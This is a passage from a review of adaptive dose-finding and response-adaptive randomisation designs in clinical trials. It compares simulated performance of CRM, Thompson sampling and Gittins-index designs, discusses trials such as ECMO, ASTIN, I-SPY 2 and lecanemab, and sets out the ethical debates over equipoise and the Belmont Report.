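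Two further drugs have no good dose, so a design should stop the trial early. One has a toxicity of 0.50 even at the lowest dose. TS_A stopped 99.5% of its trials early, whereas MTA-RA recommended a dose in one trial in ten. With the other drug, the first three doses almost never work and the rest have toxicities of 0.55 or more. TS_A stopped 94% of these trials and MTA-RA 92%, but Thompson sampling without the checks stopped only 62%. In a fifth of trials it recommended dose 4, which would cause a serious reaction in more than half of patients.

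### How the ranking changes between 20 and 50 patients

Azriel and colleagues compared the one-parameter CRM with designs that keep testing the two doses nearest the target. They ran 10,000 simulated trials of each design in each setting and followed them to 500 patients. To reduce the effect of luck, they gave each simulated patient a fixed sensitivity to the drug, so a patient who reacted to a dose in one design's trial would react to that dose, or any higher one, in every other design's trial.

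On a drug with a gently rising toxicity curve, from 0.10 at dose 1 to 0.30 at dose 6, every design did badly. With a target of 0.20 and 50 patients, the best design found the MTD in 34% of trials and the CRM in 27%, compared with 17% for a random guess among the six doses. (The MTD on this curve is dose 4, although Azriel and colleagues label it dose 3.) The doses on either side of the target have toxicities of 0.17 and 0.25, and 50 patients are far too few to tell which is closer.

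The second drug is the one that served earlier to check the consistency conditions for the CRM. Its curve is steep, and dose 3 is the MTD. With a target of 0.30, the results at 20 and 50 patients were:

| Design | Found the MTD, 20 patients | Patients on the MTD, 20 patients | Found the MTD, 50 patients | Patients on the MTD, 50 patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CRM | 50.6% | 37.2% | 65.2% | 51.2% |
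| Ivanova's up-and-down method | 51.2% | 36.2% | 69.5% | 45.6% |
| Azriel's randomised design | 47.9% | 33.5% | 65.5% | 45.6% |
| Mukerjee's equal split | 48.8% | 31.2% | 63.5% | 37.1% |

At 20 patients, the CRM and Ivanova's method perform almost equally well at finding the MTD and at treating patients at that dose. At 50 patients, Ivanova's method finds the MTD about four percentage points more often, but the CRM treats about three more patients at that dose. Mukerjee's equal split does worse than Ivanova's method on both measures at both sample sizes, so giving more patients the neighbouring dose did not by itself produce a better recommendation.

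The ranking can also reverse as trials get larger, so a comparison at one trial size can favour a design that would do worse at another. With the same drug and a target of 0.20, the CRM was the worst of six designs at 20 patients, both at finding the MTD and at giving it to patients. By 50 patients it gave the largest share of people the MTD, 44%, and ranked third at finding it. As shown earlier, the CRM can be expected to settle on the MTD in this setting. As trials grew towards 500 patients, the methods of Ivanova and Mukerjee found the MTD most often overall, while the randomised design usually gave the largest share of patients the MTD.

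### The luck of a single trial

A hospital runs a trial once, so an average over thousands of simulated trials may be a poor guide to what its own patients will get. Oron and Hoff looked at the whole spread of results from 1,000 simulated trials per drug. Each trial had 32 patients in pairs, six doses and a target of 0.30.

For one drug, the CRM gave the MTD to an average of 8.5 of the 15 pairs of patients after the first. The most common result was 11 pairs, but in 14% of trials two pairs or fewer received it. For another drug, the trials started at the MTD, and in a fifth of them the CRM left that dose after the first pair and never returned to it.

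They compared it with an up-and-down rule, under which the next pair gets a higher dose if neither patient reacts and a lower one otherwise. The rule uses no data from before the latest pair. It usually gave the MTD to five or six pairs, and in nearly all trials to between three and eight.

To find the cause of the spread, Oron and Hoff fixed the sensitivities of 32 simulated patients and changed only the order in which they joined. The CRM's results varied almost as much as before. A greedy design depends heavily on who enrols first, because the first few results determine which dose later patients get. By the eighth pair, about half of the CRM's trials had given the same dose to five pairs in a row. Those trials were no more likely than the others to have found the MTD, so settling quickly on one dose is not evidence that the dose is right.

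Oron and Hoff then drew 2,000 dose-toxicity curves at random and simulated one 25-patient trial with seven doses on each. They used a cumulative interval design and a single-patient up-and-down rule, which raises the dose after two patients in a row tolerate it and lowers it after every reaction.

| Share of trials in which | CRM | Interval design | Up-and-down |
|---|---|---|---|
| the design recommended the MTD | 53.0% | 51.4% | 51.3% |
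| at least half the patients got the MTD | 43.3% | 39.9% | 11.9% |
| fewer got it than under an equal split | 29.4% | 29.4% | 13.7% |
| ten or more patients had serious reactions | 5.1% | 10.3% | 2.7% |

The three designs are again equally good at finding the right dose. Under the greedy designs, a participant is more likely to join a trial in which most people get that dose, but also about twice as likely to join one that does worse than an equal split. The CRM is the best choice for someone who cares only about the average, but someone who wants to avoid a bad trial might prefer another design.

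Randomising does not necessarily remove this spread. Azriel's randomised design varied just as much when Oron and Hoff tested it. In the six-dose example simulated by Aziz and colleagues, the number of patients on the MTD had a standard deviation of about 8 under the CRM, 6 under TS_A and 5 under plain Thompson sampling. The smaller spread came with a lower average number of patients on the MTD.

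Oron and Flournoy revisited the question in 2024, using 500 random curves, eight doses, 30 patients and newer competing designs, including BOIN. They report that up-and-down designs find the right dose about as well as the CRM and BOIN and are much less sensitive to luck. Advocates of up-and-down methods wrote both papers, and the 2024 simulations did not include Thompson sampling or any other bandit design.

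Oron and Flournoy also warn that in every adaptive dose-finding trial, observed toxicity rates at doses well away from the target tend to be more extreme than the true rates. This bias is usually stronger under the CRM. Many safety rules use the observed rates to close doses, so they may exclude a high dose too readily.

### A comparison with faulty rivals

SEEDA-Plateau, the optimistic design with a toxicity limit, achieved its high success rate in the very large simulated trials of Shen and colleagues. On the same plateau drug, TS_A found the optimal dose less often, in 59% of trials, but with only 60 patients per trial, and it overdosed about half the share of patients that SEEDA-Plateau did.

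Shen and colleagues also report large advantages over the older designs, partly because they score every design on finding the optimal dose, while the CRM looks for the MTD. On the plateau drug, the CRM recommended dose 5, the drug's MTD, in 66% of trials, and this counted as a failure.

Other results suggest that the simulated CRM did not work properly. For a drug whose five doses had toxicities of 0.01, 0.10, 0.30, 0.70 and 0.95, the CRM reportedly gave 99.7% of patients dose 4 and then almost always recommended dose 5. After hundreds of patients on dose 4, its estimated toxicity would be close to 0.70, twice the target of 0.35. A working CRM would have moved to a lower dose, because any lower dose would have an estimate between 0 and 0.70, which is closer to the target. The results for the 3+3 rule also contain the same sequence of percentages (2.4, 12.0, 17.6 and 45.2) for three drugs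 with quite different toxicities. These simulations are therefore poor evidence that SEEDA beats either method.

The comparison with bandit algorithms that ignore toxicity is more believable. On the plateau drug, a standard optimistic algorithm recommended the optimal dose in 54% of trials but gave 45% of patients dose 5 or 6, while SEEDA gave 17% of patients those doses.

### What simulated trials leave out

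Researchers choose which drugs to simulate, and that choice can determine which design performs best. In the six-dose example, the investigators' prior guess that the MTD was dose 4 was correct. Oron and Hoff tried the CRM with three different priors. When the MTD was the highest of six doses, the CRM found it in 29%, 41% or 7% of trials, depending on the prior. The prior that led to 7% did best when the MTD was dose 3. Results differed as much between priors for the same design as between designs.

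Random curves reduce this problem but don't remove it, since researchers still choose the family of curves. Oron and Flournoy left out very steep and very shallow curves. Oron and Hoff left out drugs with no suitable dose and drugs with two nearly equal ones, which they say makes their success rates somewhat optimistic.

Counting only recommendations of the best dose can also overstate how badly a design performs. One of the nine drugs simulated by Aziz and colleagues has toxicities of 0.25, 0.33 and 0.39 at doses 4, 5 and 6, and the CRM recommended these doses in 29%, 31% and 28% of trials. Dose 5 is closest to the target of 0.30, so the CRM counts as wrong in 69% of trials, even though dose 4 would be almost as good for patients.

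In most of these simulations, every outcome is known before the next patients arrive. If investigators need four weeks to observe each group, 12 groups of three take at least 48 weeks, even if new patients are always waiting. Investigators who don't want to turn people away must choose doses before some results are known, and the simulated success rates don't reflect this.

Simulations also use a fixed list of doses, usually six or more, and the length of the list matters more than the choice of design. When Oron and Hoff cut the number of doses from seven to four, the share of trials that found the MTD rose from about 52% to between 75% and 78% for all three designs. Part of the rise occurs because the MTD is more often the lowest or highest dose on a shorter list, where it is easier to find. A shorter list also leaves wider gaps between doses, so the best dose on the list may be further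 from the one patients need. Oron and Hoff prefer to estimate the dose on a continuous scale. For trials that must choose from a list, they recommend at least five or six patients per dose. With about 20 patients and six or more doses, they would expect no design to find the MTD more than half the time.

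## What adaptive allocation has gained and cost in comparative trials

By phase II or III, investigators have fewer doses to compare and more patients, often hundreds. They usually finish with a statistical test of whether one treatment or dose beats another. If they have given few patients the worse treatment, they have little data on it, so the test has less power, or chance of detecting a real difference.

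Response-adaptive randomisation is the usual way to favour the treatment that is doing better. Investigators still assign patients by chance, but they change the odds as results come in. Thompson sampling is the oldest version.

### The price in a two-arm trial

Villar, Bowden and Wason (2015), in *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials*, simulated trials of 148 patients comparing a control that works 30% of the time with a new treatment that works 50% of the time. Equal randomisation has about an 80% chance of detecting the difference in trials of this size.

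| Design | Patients on the better treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 59.2 | 81% |
| Thompson sampling | 69% | 64.9 | 80% |
| Gittins index | 86% | 70.2 | 36% |
| Greedy | 78% | 67.8 | 23% |

Giving every patient the better treatment would have produced 74 successes on average. The Gittins design came within four of that but lost more than half of the statistical power.

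Thompson sampling did well here partly because Villar and colleagues used a cautious version. It raises each treatment's probability of being the best to a power that grows from 0 at the start of the trial to 1/2 at the end, then rescales the results to add up to 1. If the new treatment has a 90% chance of being better halfway through the trial, the next patient has a 63% chance of getting it. This version's false-positive rate was 6.6%, against about 5% for equal randomisation, so its statistical power would be somewhat lower than the table shows if the test were adjusted to match equal randomisation's rate.

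The Gittins design lost power because it gave the control to only 19 patients on average. The standard error of the difference between the two observed success rates is 0.079 with 74 patients on each treatment, but 0.114 with 19 on one and 129 on the other. The larger standard error alone would cut the power from 81% to about 54%. The rest of the loss probably comes from trials in which even fewer patients got the control, and from the adjusted test that Villar and colleagues needed to keep false positives at 5%.

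The Gittins design abandoned the better treatment in only 0.35% of the simulated trials, compared with 17% for the greedy design. Investigators using the Gittins design would therefore nearly always end up favouring the right treatment, but because of its low power, the difference would not be statistically significant in most trials. They would also overestimate the treatment's advantage because, like the optimal design for rare diseases described earlier, the Gittins design underestimates the success rate of the treatment it drops. The control appeared to work 23% of the time instead of 30%, so the average estimated difference was 27 percentage points instead of the true 20.

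### Why more arms help

The conflict is milder when a trial compares several new treatments with a control. Villar and colleagues simulated four-arm trials of 423 patients, in which the control and two new treatments work 30% of the time and the third new treatment works 50% of the time.

| Design | Patients on the best treatment | Successes | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 25% | 148.0 | 81% |
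| Thompson sampling | 53% | 172.2 | 88% |
| Gittins index | 83% | 198.3 | 43% |
| Controlled Gittins | 64% | 182.1 | 93% |

In the controlled Gittins design, one patient in four gets the control regardless of the results, and the Gittins index allocates the rest among the three new treatments. About 106 patients get the control, as under equal randomisation, but about 271 get the best treatment instead of 106. This lowers the standard error of the difference between these two arms from 0.066 to 0.054, which makes the test more powerful. The extra patients come from the two ineffective treatments, and there is little value in measuring the effects of those precisely.

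The controlled design, which protects the control, had 16 fewer successes than the plain Gittins design but 34 more than equal randomisation. The gain in successes over equal randomisation was smaller in a trial of 80 patients, meant to represent a rare disease, with four treatments that work 30%, 40%, 50% and 60% of the time. There, the controlled design averaged 38.3 successes with 35% power, against 36.0 successes with 30% power for equal randomisation.

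### Putting chance back into the Gittins rule

The Gittins rule has two practical drawbacks for a clinical trial. It needs each patient's outcome before the next patient arrives, and its assignments are not random. A doctor who has seen the results can work out what the next patient will get, and might hold back a frail patient until the preferred treatment comes up, so that the groups would differ in frailty as well as treatment.

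In 2015 Villar and colleagues also proposed a randomised version, the forward-looking Gittins index, for patients who join in blocks. Before each block, the investigators calculate how often the Gittins rule would choose each treatment for the patients in the block, averaging over their possible outcomes. They then randomise everyone in the block with those probabilities.

Suppose two patients have taken treatment A, with one success and one failure, and nobody has taken treatment B. If every success rate is equally likely at the start and the discount factor is 0.99, the Gittins index is 0.784 for A and 0.870 for B. In a block of two, the first patient would get B under the Gittins rule. If that treatment succeeded, B's index would rise to 0.910 and the second patient would also get B. If it failed, B's index would fall to 0.701 and the second patient would get A. Each outcome has a probability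 of one half, so an average of 1.5 of the two patients would get B, and the investigators randomise each patient to B with a probability of 75%.

With blocks of one patient, this is the ordinary Gittins rule. With a single block for the whole trial, it amounts to equal randomisation. The block size therefore sets the balance between treating participants and learning, as Williamson and Villar (2019), in *A response‐adaptive randomization procedure for multi‐armed clinical trials with normally distributed outcomes*, show for a design they built for measurements such as tumour shrinkage. Smith and Villar (2017), in *Bayesian adaptive bandit-based designs using the Gittins index for multi-armed trials*, had already used Gittins indices for such outcomes. Williamson and Villar simulated a phase II cancer trial with 72 patients and two treatments:

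| Design | Patients on the better treatment | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Equal randomisation | 50% | 79% |
| Forward-looking Gittins, blocks of 36 | 71% | 70% |
| Forward-looking Gittins, blocks of 18 | 80% | 53% |
| Forward-looking Gittins, blocks of 9 | 84% | 42% |
| Forward-looking Gittins, one patient at a time | 87% | 33% |
| Thompson sampling, one patient at a time | 70% | 74% |

Compared with equal randomisation, two blocks of 36 give 15 more patients the better treatment but lower statistical power by nine percentage points. With smaller blocks, fewer additional patients get the better treatment for each point of power lost.

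One version of adaptive allocation, for trials with several new treatments, never lets the probability of assigning a patient to the control fall below an equal share. This makes no sense with two arms, because at most half of the patients would get the new treatment. In simulated trials with three arms and 120 patients, this version and Thompson sampling both did well on power, bias and the share of patients on the best arm.

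Another solution is to change the test. If a Gittins design keeps favouring a treatment, that is evidence for the treatment. *A novel statistical test for treatment differences in clinical trials* (Barnett, Villar and colleagues, 2021) proposes counting the blocks in which the design gave the new treatment a probability above one half. In one example with ten blocks of two patients, the design would favour the new treatment in all ten blocks only 4.3% of the time if the treatments were equally good. In the paper's simulations, this test had nearly as much power as a standard test after equal randomisation. It can show that one treatment is better, but investigators still need a separate method to estimate by how much.

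### The objections of Korn and Freidlin and of Thall, Fox and Wathen

In 2011, Edward Korn and Boris Freidlin, statisticians at the US National Cancer Institute, concluded that adaptive randomisation offers participants modest benefits at best. Peter Thall, Patricia Fox and Kyle Wathen raised further objections in 2015, although Thall and Wathen had proposed the cautious version of Thompson sampling that Villar and colleagues tested. The critics mainly object that adaptive randomisation reduces power in two-arm trials, that changes in the patient mix bias the results, and that bad luck can send most patients to the worse treatment.

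In *Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, Robertson, Lee and colleagues (2023) reply that these critics mostly tested a single family of rules, based on Thompson sampling, and that an equal split doesn't always give the most power. When the outcome is success or failure, power is greatest if each treatment's share of patients is proportional to √(*p*(1 − *p*)), where *p* is its success rate. For success rates of 30% and 50%, this gives the better treatment 52% of patients. For rates of 70% and 90%, it gives the better treatment only 40%, so maximising power can put more participants on the worse treatment.

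Another rule, published in 2001, minimises the number of failures for a fixed power by making each treatment's share of patients proportional to the square root of its success rate. For rates of 30% and 50%, the better treatment gets 56% of the patients, which in the 148-patient trial is 83 people instead of 74. Power is practically the same as with an equal split, but the rule adds only about two successes, compared with almost 6 for Thompson sampling and 11 for the Gittins design. Robertson and colleagues are right that adaptive randomisation need not reduce power, but in a two-arm trial the rules that preserve power also do little for participants. Korn and Freidlin's verdict is therefore nearly right for two arms. It is much less convincing for trials with several arms, where the controlled Gittins design improved both power and participants' treatment.

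*A historical note*, which belatedly published a 2011 reply to Korn and Freidlin, adds that their conclusion depends on other choices, such as using an outcome that investigators can observe quickly. *Designing and Evaluating Bayesian Advanced Adaptive Randomised Clinical Trials*, a 2025 practical guide, similarly bases its advice on the number of arms. It suggests fixed or fairly restricted allocation for two arms. For several arms with a common control, it suggests a high fixed share for the control and adaptive randomisation among the other arms.

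A subtler problem is that adaptive allocation can make identical treatments look different when the patient mix changes during a trial. Suppose the first 50 patients are sicker and recover 30% of the time on either treatment, while the next 50 recover 50% of the time. The investigators split the first 50 equally. By chance treatment A looks better, so 40 of the next 50 get A and 10 get B. The expected recovery rate is then 42% for A and 36% for B, because a larger share of A's patients joined later.

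Robertson and colleagues report simulations in which 100 patients joined in groups of ten and the success rates of two identical treatments rose steadily, by 24 percentage points over the trial. This trend raised the false-positive rate of the forward-looking Gittins design from 5% to almost 25%, and that of the cautious version of Thompson sampling from about 9% to almost 15%. The rate for the rule based on √*p* stayed just above 5%, because that rule never departs far from an equal split.

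Investigators can correct for drift by comparing only patients who joined in the same period. In the example with 50 sicker patients, that comparison would show no difference between A and B. They can also use a re-randomisation test, in which a computer keeps the patients' outcomes fixed, repeats the allocation thousands of times under the same rule, and counts how often chance alone would produce a difference as large as the one observed. This test protects against drift of any shape, even if nobody knows it has occurred. Both methods reduce power. Robertson and colleagues argue that only large changes, of about 25 percentage points, do serious harm. Changes are most likely in epidemics and in trials that run for years, but few researchers have measured how large they are.

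Adaptive allocation can, by bad luck, give more patients the worse treatment. In some of the simulations by Thall, Fox and Wathen, Thompson sampling had up to a 43% chance of giving the worse treatment to at least 20 more patients than the better one, in trials of up to 200 patients. Robertson and colleagues ran similar simulations with 200 patients and success rates of 25% and 35%. The chance of such an imbalance was 14% under Thompson sampling, 7% when a coin toss decided each patient's treatment, and 1% or less under four other adaptive rules. When the better treatment's success rate was above about 40%, every adaptive rule they tested was less likely than coin tossing to produce such an imbalance.

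The imbalance is therefore most likely when it does the least harm. With success rates of 25% and 35%, giving 110 patients the worse treatment and 90 the better one produces one fewer success on average than an equal split. But some trials will have a much larger imbalance, and a good average across trials does not help the patients in them.

To reduce these risks, most investigators begin with a burn-in, a period of fixed randomisation before adaptive allocation starts. Wilson, Julious and colleagues (2025), in *Response adaptive randomisation in clinical trials*, surveyed 65 trials and found a burn-in in 57 of them, typically covering a fifth of the patients. Tang and colleagues later found that in two-arm trials, even a burn-in of more than half the trial reduced the excess of false positives without removing it, and that investigators also needed exact tests.

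Statisticians have worked more on false positives and power than on estimating the size of the effect. In *Statistical inference under response-adaptive experimental designs*, Song, Williams and colleagues (2026) reviewed 36 studies of how to analyse adaptive trials. Of the studies for which each measure was relevant, 26 of 32 calculated power, but only 8 of 35 calculated the bias of the estimates. This gap is serious because a doctor choosing between a mildly toxic treatment and a very toxic one needs to know how much better the toxic one works.

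### ECMO, 1985

The first well-known trial to use response-adaptive randomisation ended in a dispute. Doctors in Michigan tested extracorporeal membrane oxygenation (ECMO), in which a machine outside the body adds oxygen to the blood, in newborns with severe breathing failure. They assigned each baby by drawing a ball from an urn, which began with one ball for ECMO and one for conventional treatment, and then putting it back. They added a ball for the same treatment if the baby survived, or for the other treatment if the baby died.

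The first baby got ECMO and survived, and the second got conventional treatment and died. The urn then held three ECMO balls and one conventional ball. The next ten babies all got ECMO and survived, so only one of the twelve babies in the trial had received conventional treatment.

Such a lopsided allocation was fairly likely if every baby on ECMO survived: with three ECMO balls and one conventional ball in the urn, the chance of ten more ECMO assignments in a row was 3/4 × 4/5 × … × 12/13, or 23%. Statisticians disagreed about what the result proved. If the treatments were equally good and the urn had made all 12 assignments, the chance of this exact pattern would be 1/2 × 1/3 × 3/13, or about 4%. A standard exact test, which doesn't account for the urn, gives 1/12, or about 8%. All the evidence against conventional treatment in the trial came from one baby, who might have been sicker than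 the others.

Partly because of this imbalance, doctors in Boston ran a second trial, using fixed randomisation at first. Four of the ten babies on conventional treatment died, and none of the nine on ECMO did. The doctors then gave ECMO to 20 more babies, of whom one died. In a larger British trial published in 1996, 54 of 92 babies on conventional treatment died, compared with 30 of 93 on ECMO.

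The urn in the Michigan trial favoured the better treatment, which served the babies in that trial very well. But the trial produced too little evidence to settle which treatment was better, and many babies in the later trials received the worse one. Assigning a fixed share of babies to the control would have given more of them the worse treatment in the first trial, but might have spared some in the next two. Robertson and colleagues say the controversy largely explains why investigators made little use of adaptive randomisation for the following 20 years, and that critics still cite the urn as an argument against very different allocation rules.

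### ASTIN: 15 doses and no effect

ASTIN, published in 2003, was one of the first large dose-finding trials to use a Bayesian adaptive design. It tested a drug meant to limit brain damage after a stroke by blocking a type of white blood cell. Patients got one of 15 doses or a placebo, and the main outcome was their recovery after 90 days.

As results arrived, a computer updated the dose-response curve and chose the dose that would most reduce uncertainty about the response at the smallest dose with nearly the full benefit. It also kept a minimum share of patients on placebo. The aim was to learn about the curve rather than to treat the next patient as well as possible. Because recovery took 90 days to measure, the investigators used patients' earlier scores to predict their final ones.

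The investigators stopped the trial for futility after 966 of a maximum 1,300 patients because they had found no effective dose. Stopping early spared up to 334 people a drug that did not work. The participants gained nothing from the adaptive allocation itself, because no dose was better than any other. Testing 15 doses did make the negative result more convincing. After a trial of two or three doses, supporters of the drug could more easily have argued that the right dose lay between or above them.

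### BATTLE and I-SPY 2

Two cancer trials later made adaptive allocation familiar. In both, investigators adjusted the odds of receiving each treatment separately for patients with different tumour markers, hoping to match treatments to the patients they would help.

BATTLE enrolled 341 people whose lung cancer had progressed after chemotherapy and randomised 255 of them among four treatments: erlotinib, vandetanib, sorafenib, and erlotinib with bexarotene. The first 97 had equal chances of each treatment. After that, a Bayesian model estimated how well each treatment controlled the disease for eight weeks in patients with similar markers, and investigators set new patients' chances of each treatment in proportion to those estimates.

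In BATTLE, 105 patients received sorafenib, 54 received vandetanib, and 59 and 37 received the other two treatments. After eight weeks, the disease was under control in 46% of patients overall and 58% of those on sorafenib, which looked especially promising in patients with a KRAS mutation. But the trial had no standard treatment as a protected control, and the investigators concluded that combining markers into broad groups had weakened the design. A later phase III trial, MISSION, found that sorafenib did not help similar patients live longer. BATTLE showed that investigators could take biopsies and update the allocation odds in time to treat patients, but its most striking medical result did not lead to a new treatment.

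I-SPY 2, which began in 2010, tests drugs given before surgery to women with high-risk early breast cancer. Three markers divide the patients into eight subtypes. About a fifth of patients get standard chemotherapy. The rest get one of several new drugs, usually added to chemotherapy, and their odds of getting each drug depend on the probability that it beats the control in their subtype. The main outcome is whether any invasive cancer remains at surgery, which investigators learn within months. A drug "graduates" when it has at least an 85% predicted chance of success in a 300-patient phase III trial for some group of patients, and investigators drop it if its chances look poor in every group.

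Veliparib, given with carboplatin, was one of the first drugs to graduate. In triple-negative breast cancer, the model estimated that the combination cleared the cancer in 51% of patients, against 26% for the control. Across all subtypes, only 72 patients had received the combination and 44 the control. A larger phase III trial then confirmed that the combination worked, but carboplatin without veliparib did just as well. Adaptive randomisation had correctly identified a better treatment and the patients it suited, but no allocation rule could have separated the effects of two drugs that were always given together.

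Berry, one of the designers of I-SPY 2, writes that it proves a trial can produce good science and good treatment for its participants at once. It could do both partly because it has many arms and a protected control, the conditions under which simulated adaptive designs do best, and because its outcome is known soon enough to change later patients' allocation odds.

### Lecanemab: an adaptive trial that led to an approved dose

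A more recent trial tested five dose schedules of lecanemab, an antibody for early Alzheimer's disease, against a placebo. The investigators assigned the first 196 patients with fixed odds, putting twice as many on the placebo as on any one schedule. They then repeatedly updated the odds to favour schedules more likely to be the smallest with at least 90% of the maximum benefit.

Of the 854 patients who received treatment, 245 got the placebo. Of the other 609, 414 got one of the two highest-dose schedules (10 mg per kilogram of body weight, either monthly or every two weeks), and 195 got one of the three lower schedules, which worked less well. Equal randomisation among the five schedules would have put about 365 patients on the three lower ones.

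The mix of patients in each group also changed during the trial. Lecanemab can cause brain swelling, especially in people with the APOE4 gene variant, so regulators asked the investigators to stop giving carriers the highest dose. As a result, about 30% of the patients on that dose carried the variant, compared with about 70% of those on placebo, and some of the difference in outcomes between the groups could have come from their genes.

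The adaptive trial of lecanemab missed its main goal, which was an 80% probability after 12 months that the drug slowed decline by at least a quarter. The estimated probability was 64%. The results after 18 months looked better for the highest dose, so the company chose it for a conventional phase III trial with 1,795 patients. In that trial, decline was 27% slower on the drug than on the placebo, and the FDA approved lecanemab at that dose. The adaptive trial found a useful dose, but a randomised trial with equal groups was still needed to show reliably how much it helped.

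### How often investigators use these designs, and what they report

*Response-adaptive randomization in clinical trials*, an editorial by Robertson, Sverdlov and colleagues (2026), summarises three surveys of the method. One found 39 completed or ongoing trials in a regulatory database, including trials that supported the approval of lecanemab and of the insomnia drug lemborexant. *A practical review of response-adaptive randomization* (2026) covers 2015 to 2024 and identifies 19 trials that used the method to put more patients on the better treatment.

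The largest survey, by Wilson and colleagues, covers 65 trials. It lists none between the ECMO trial of 1985 and 2003, though they seem to have missed a fluoxetine trial from 1994. Of the 65 trials, 62% had a phase II component and 83% used Bayesian rules. Half restricted the allocation, most often by fixing the share of patients assigned to the control. Wilson and colleagues left out phase I trials, so the survey doesn't cover most of the dose-finding designs described earlier.

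The surveyed trials used 22% fewer patients than planned on average, and none gave more patients to the least effective arm. Both findings are weaker than they sound. The 22% is the average of 36 trials, including one that counts as a 92% reduction because it closed after recruiting only four people with a rare condition. Without that trial, the average is about 19%. Most of the reduction probably comes from stopping early, which investigators can also do with equal randomisation.

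The finding about allocation is based on 14 of the 64 sets of results, in which more patients got the most effective arm than the least effective one. Wilson and colleagues judged the question not applicable to 47 sets, for example because no treatment worked, and the answer was unclear for the other three. Only 14 of the 64 reported how the allocation odds changed during the trial. Only 8 corrected for changes over time, all of them from platform trials, which add and drop treatments as they go. Readers can therefore rarely check from published reports how many participants were better off than they would have been under equal randomisation.

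### What regulators accept

Regulators allow adaptive allocation. In its 2019 guidance on adaptive designs, the FDA accepts that response-adaptive randomisation need not increase false positives if the analysis takes the design into account. It lets companies use simulations to estimate the error rates of complex designs, but simulations cover only the scenarios included in them. It also advises that response-adaptive randomisation works best when outcomes arrive quickly. In the trials that Wilson and colleagues surveyed, the main outcome typically took eight weeks to observe, and in one it took three years.

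*Implementing response-adaptive randomisation in stratified rare-disease trials* notes that uptake of response-adaptive randomisation remains low, although health authorities have recently encouraged it. The International Council for Harmonisation, through which regulators and drug companies agree on common standards, released a draft guideline on adaptive designs, E20, for consultation in 2025. It was still a draft in May 2026. Until the council adopts a final version, a company planning a confirmatory trial in several countries has to agree its allocation rule, simulations and final analysis with each regulator.

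## What is owed to a person who joins a trial

The four views disagree about whether an investigator may give a participant a dose that currently looks worse to benefit later patients. Simulations can't settle this moral question. Shu and O'Quigley say no, and people who prioritize the final recommendation say yes. Berry would allow it when the total benefit is larger, and the compromise designs allow it within safety limits.

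### The Belmont Report

In the United States, the discussion usually starts from the Belmont Report, which a national commission issued in 1979 (HHS, *Read the Belmont Report*). The report distinguishes practice, which is designed solely to benefit an individual patient and has a reasonable expectation of success, from research, which is designed to test a hypothesis and add to general knowledge.

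A phase I cancer trial is research by this definition, although its participants also get their treatment from it. The commission accepted that research and treatment can be combined. It wanted the distinction mainly to identify which activities need an ethics review, and its rule was that any activity with an element of research needs one.

One of the commission's three principles is beneficence, the duty to protect people from harm and promote their well-being. The commission cited the physiologist Claude Bernard, who held that no one should injure a person, however much others might benefit. But it added that doctors can avoid harm only by learning what is harmful, and that learning this may expose people to risk.

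Bernard's rule clearly forbids giving someone a dose that investigators know to be dangerous. It is less clear about a dose that is only less likely than another to be the right one. In the earlier Thompson sampling example, dose 4 had a 46% chance of being the maximum tolerated dose (MTD) and dose 3 had a 28% chance. Dose 3 is the worse choice for a patient on current evidence, but it may turn out to be the better dose.

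Berry calls the Belmont Report outdated. He thinks the best goal for clinical research is to treat patients effectively, and that testing hypotheses is at least one step removed from that goal. Beauchamp and Saghai (2012), in *The historical foundations of the research-practice distinction in bioethics*, give his complaint some support by describing the approach of the commission that wrote the report as a "segregation model" of research and practice. But the commission accepted that research and practice can go on together, so a trial like I-SPY 2, which Berry offers as proof that they can, does not contradict its position.

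A revision based on Berry's principles might also protect participants less. If everyone counts equally and there are thousands of later patients, a small gain for each of them can outweigh a serious loss to one participant. Bernard's rule, taken literally, does not allow researchers to harm a participant for the benefit of others.

### Clinical equipoise

Doctors owe their patients the best available treatment, so assigning treatment at random needs a justification. The legal scholar Charles Fried argued in 1974 that doctors may do so when they are truly uncertain which treatment is better, a state he called equipoise.

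The philosopher Benjamin Freedman thought this standard, which he called theoretical equipoise, was too fragile. *Equipoise and the Ethics of Clinical Research* (1987) describes it as balanced on a knife's edge, because the slightest evidence upsets it. In Berry's four-patient example, the first patient's result would end it.

Freedman instead proposed clinical equipoise, which exists when expert clinicians honestly disagree about which treatment is better. A doctor who favours one treatment may still enrol patients, as long as responsible and competent colleagues favour the other. Freedman argued that good medicine depends on professional consensus, so a doctor's hunch has no ethical weight if the evidence for it would not convince other doctors. He also required that a trial, if successful, be likely to settle the disagreement.

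Some trialists have a separate committee review the interim results so that the investigators remain uncertain. Freedman called an agreement to stay ignorant unethical, and compared it to not calling the laboratory for a patient's test results. Berry says much the same about investigators who blind themselves to outcomes. Freedman would let the trial continue unchanged until the results could persuade any open-minded clinician, whereas Berry would use them to choose the next patient's treatment.

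Clinical equipoise seems to permit more exploration than Shu and O'Quigley do. In the earlier example, the continual reassessment method (CRM) and escalation with overdose control chose doses two levels apart for the next patient after the same three results, although experts designed both methods to serve that patient. If competent doctors would also disagree, an investigator could choose between these doses partly for the information each would provide. The greedy rule doesn't allow this because it follows a single model's estimate.

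### Changing the odds during a trial

The clinical researcher Scott Saxman objected in 2015 that adaptive randomisation destroys equipoise as soon as the first results change the odds of assignment. After that, investigators knowingly assign some patients to a treatment they have reason to think is worse.

London (2017), in *Learning health systems, clinical equipoise and the ethics of response adaptive randomisation*, replied that this argument treats the odds of being assigned a treatment as one person's beliefs. He suggested treating them instead as the chance that a random doctor in an ideal health system would recommend that treatment to the patient. As evidence accumulates, doctors change their minds at different speeds, and the odds change with them.

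Suppose treatment A has worked in 6 of 20 trial patients and treatment B in 12 of 20. A doctor with no earlier experience would choose B. Another doctor has experience equivalent to 40 patients on each treatment, with 24 successes on A and 16 on B. Adding the trial's results gives 30 of 60 for A and 28 of 60 for B, so this doctor still recommends A. If ten more patients on each treatment respond at the same rates as in the trial, the totals become 33 of 70 and 34 of 70, and the second doctor would also recommend B.

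London requires that at least one expert community still regard each treatment in the trial as the best for that patient. A treatment that fails this condition doesn't become acceptable because the patient has only a small chance of receiving it. In the earlier example of TS_A, the version of Thompson sampling with a safety check, the next group had an 18% chance of getting dose 5, which had a 70% chance of being above the MTD. If no competent doctor would give dose 5 outright, London's principle also rules out giving patients an 18% chance of it.

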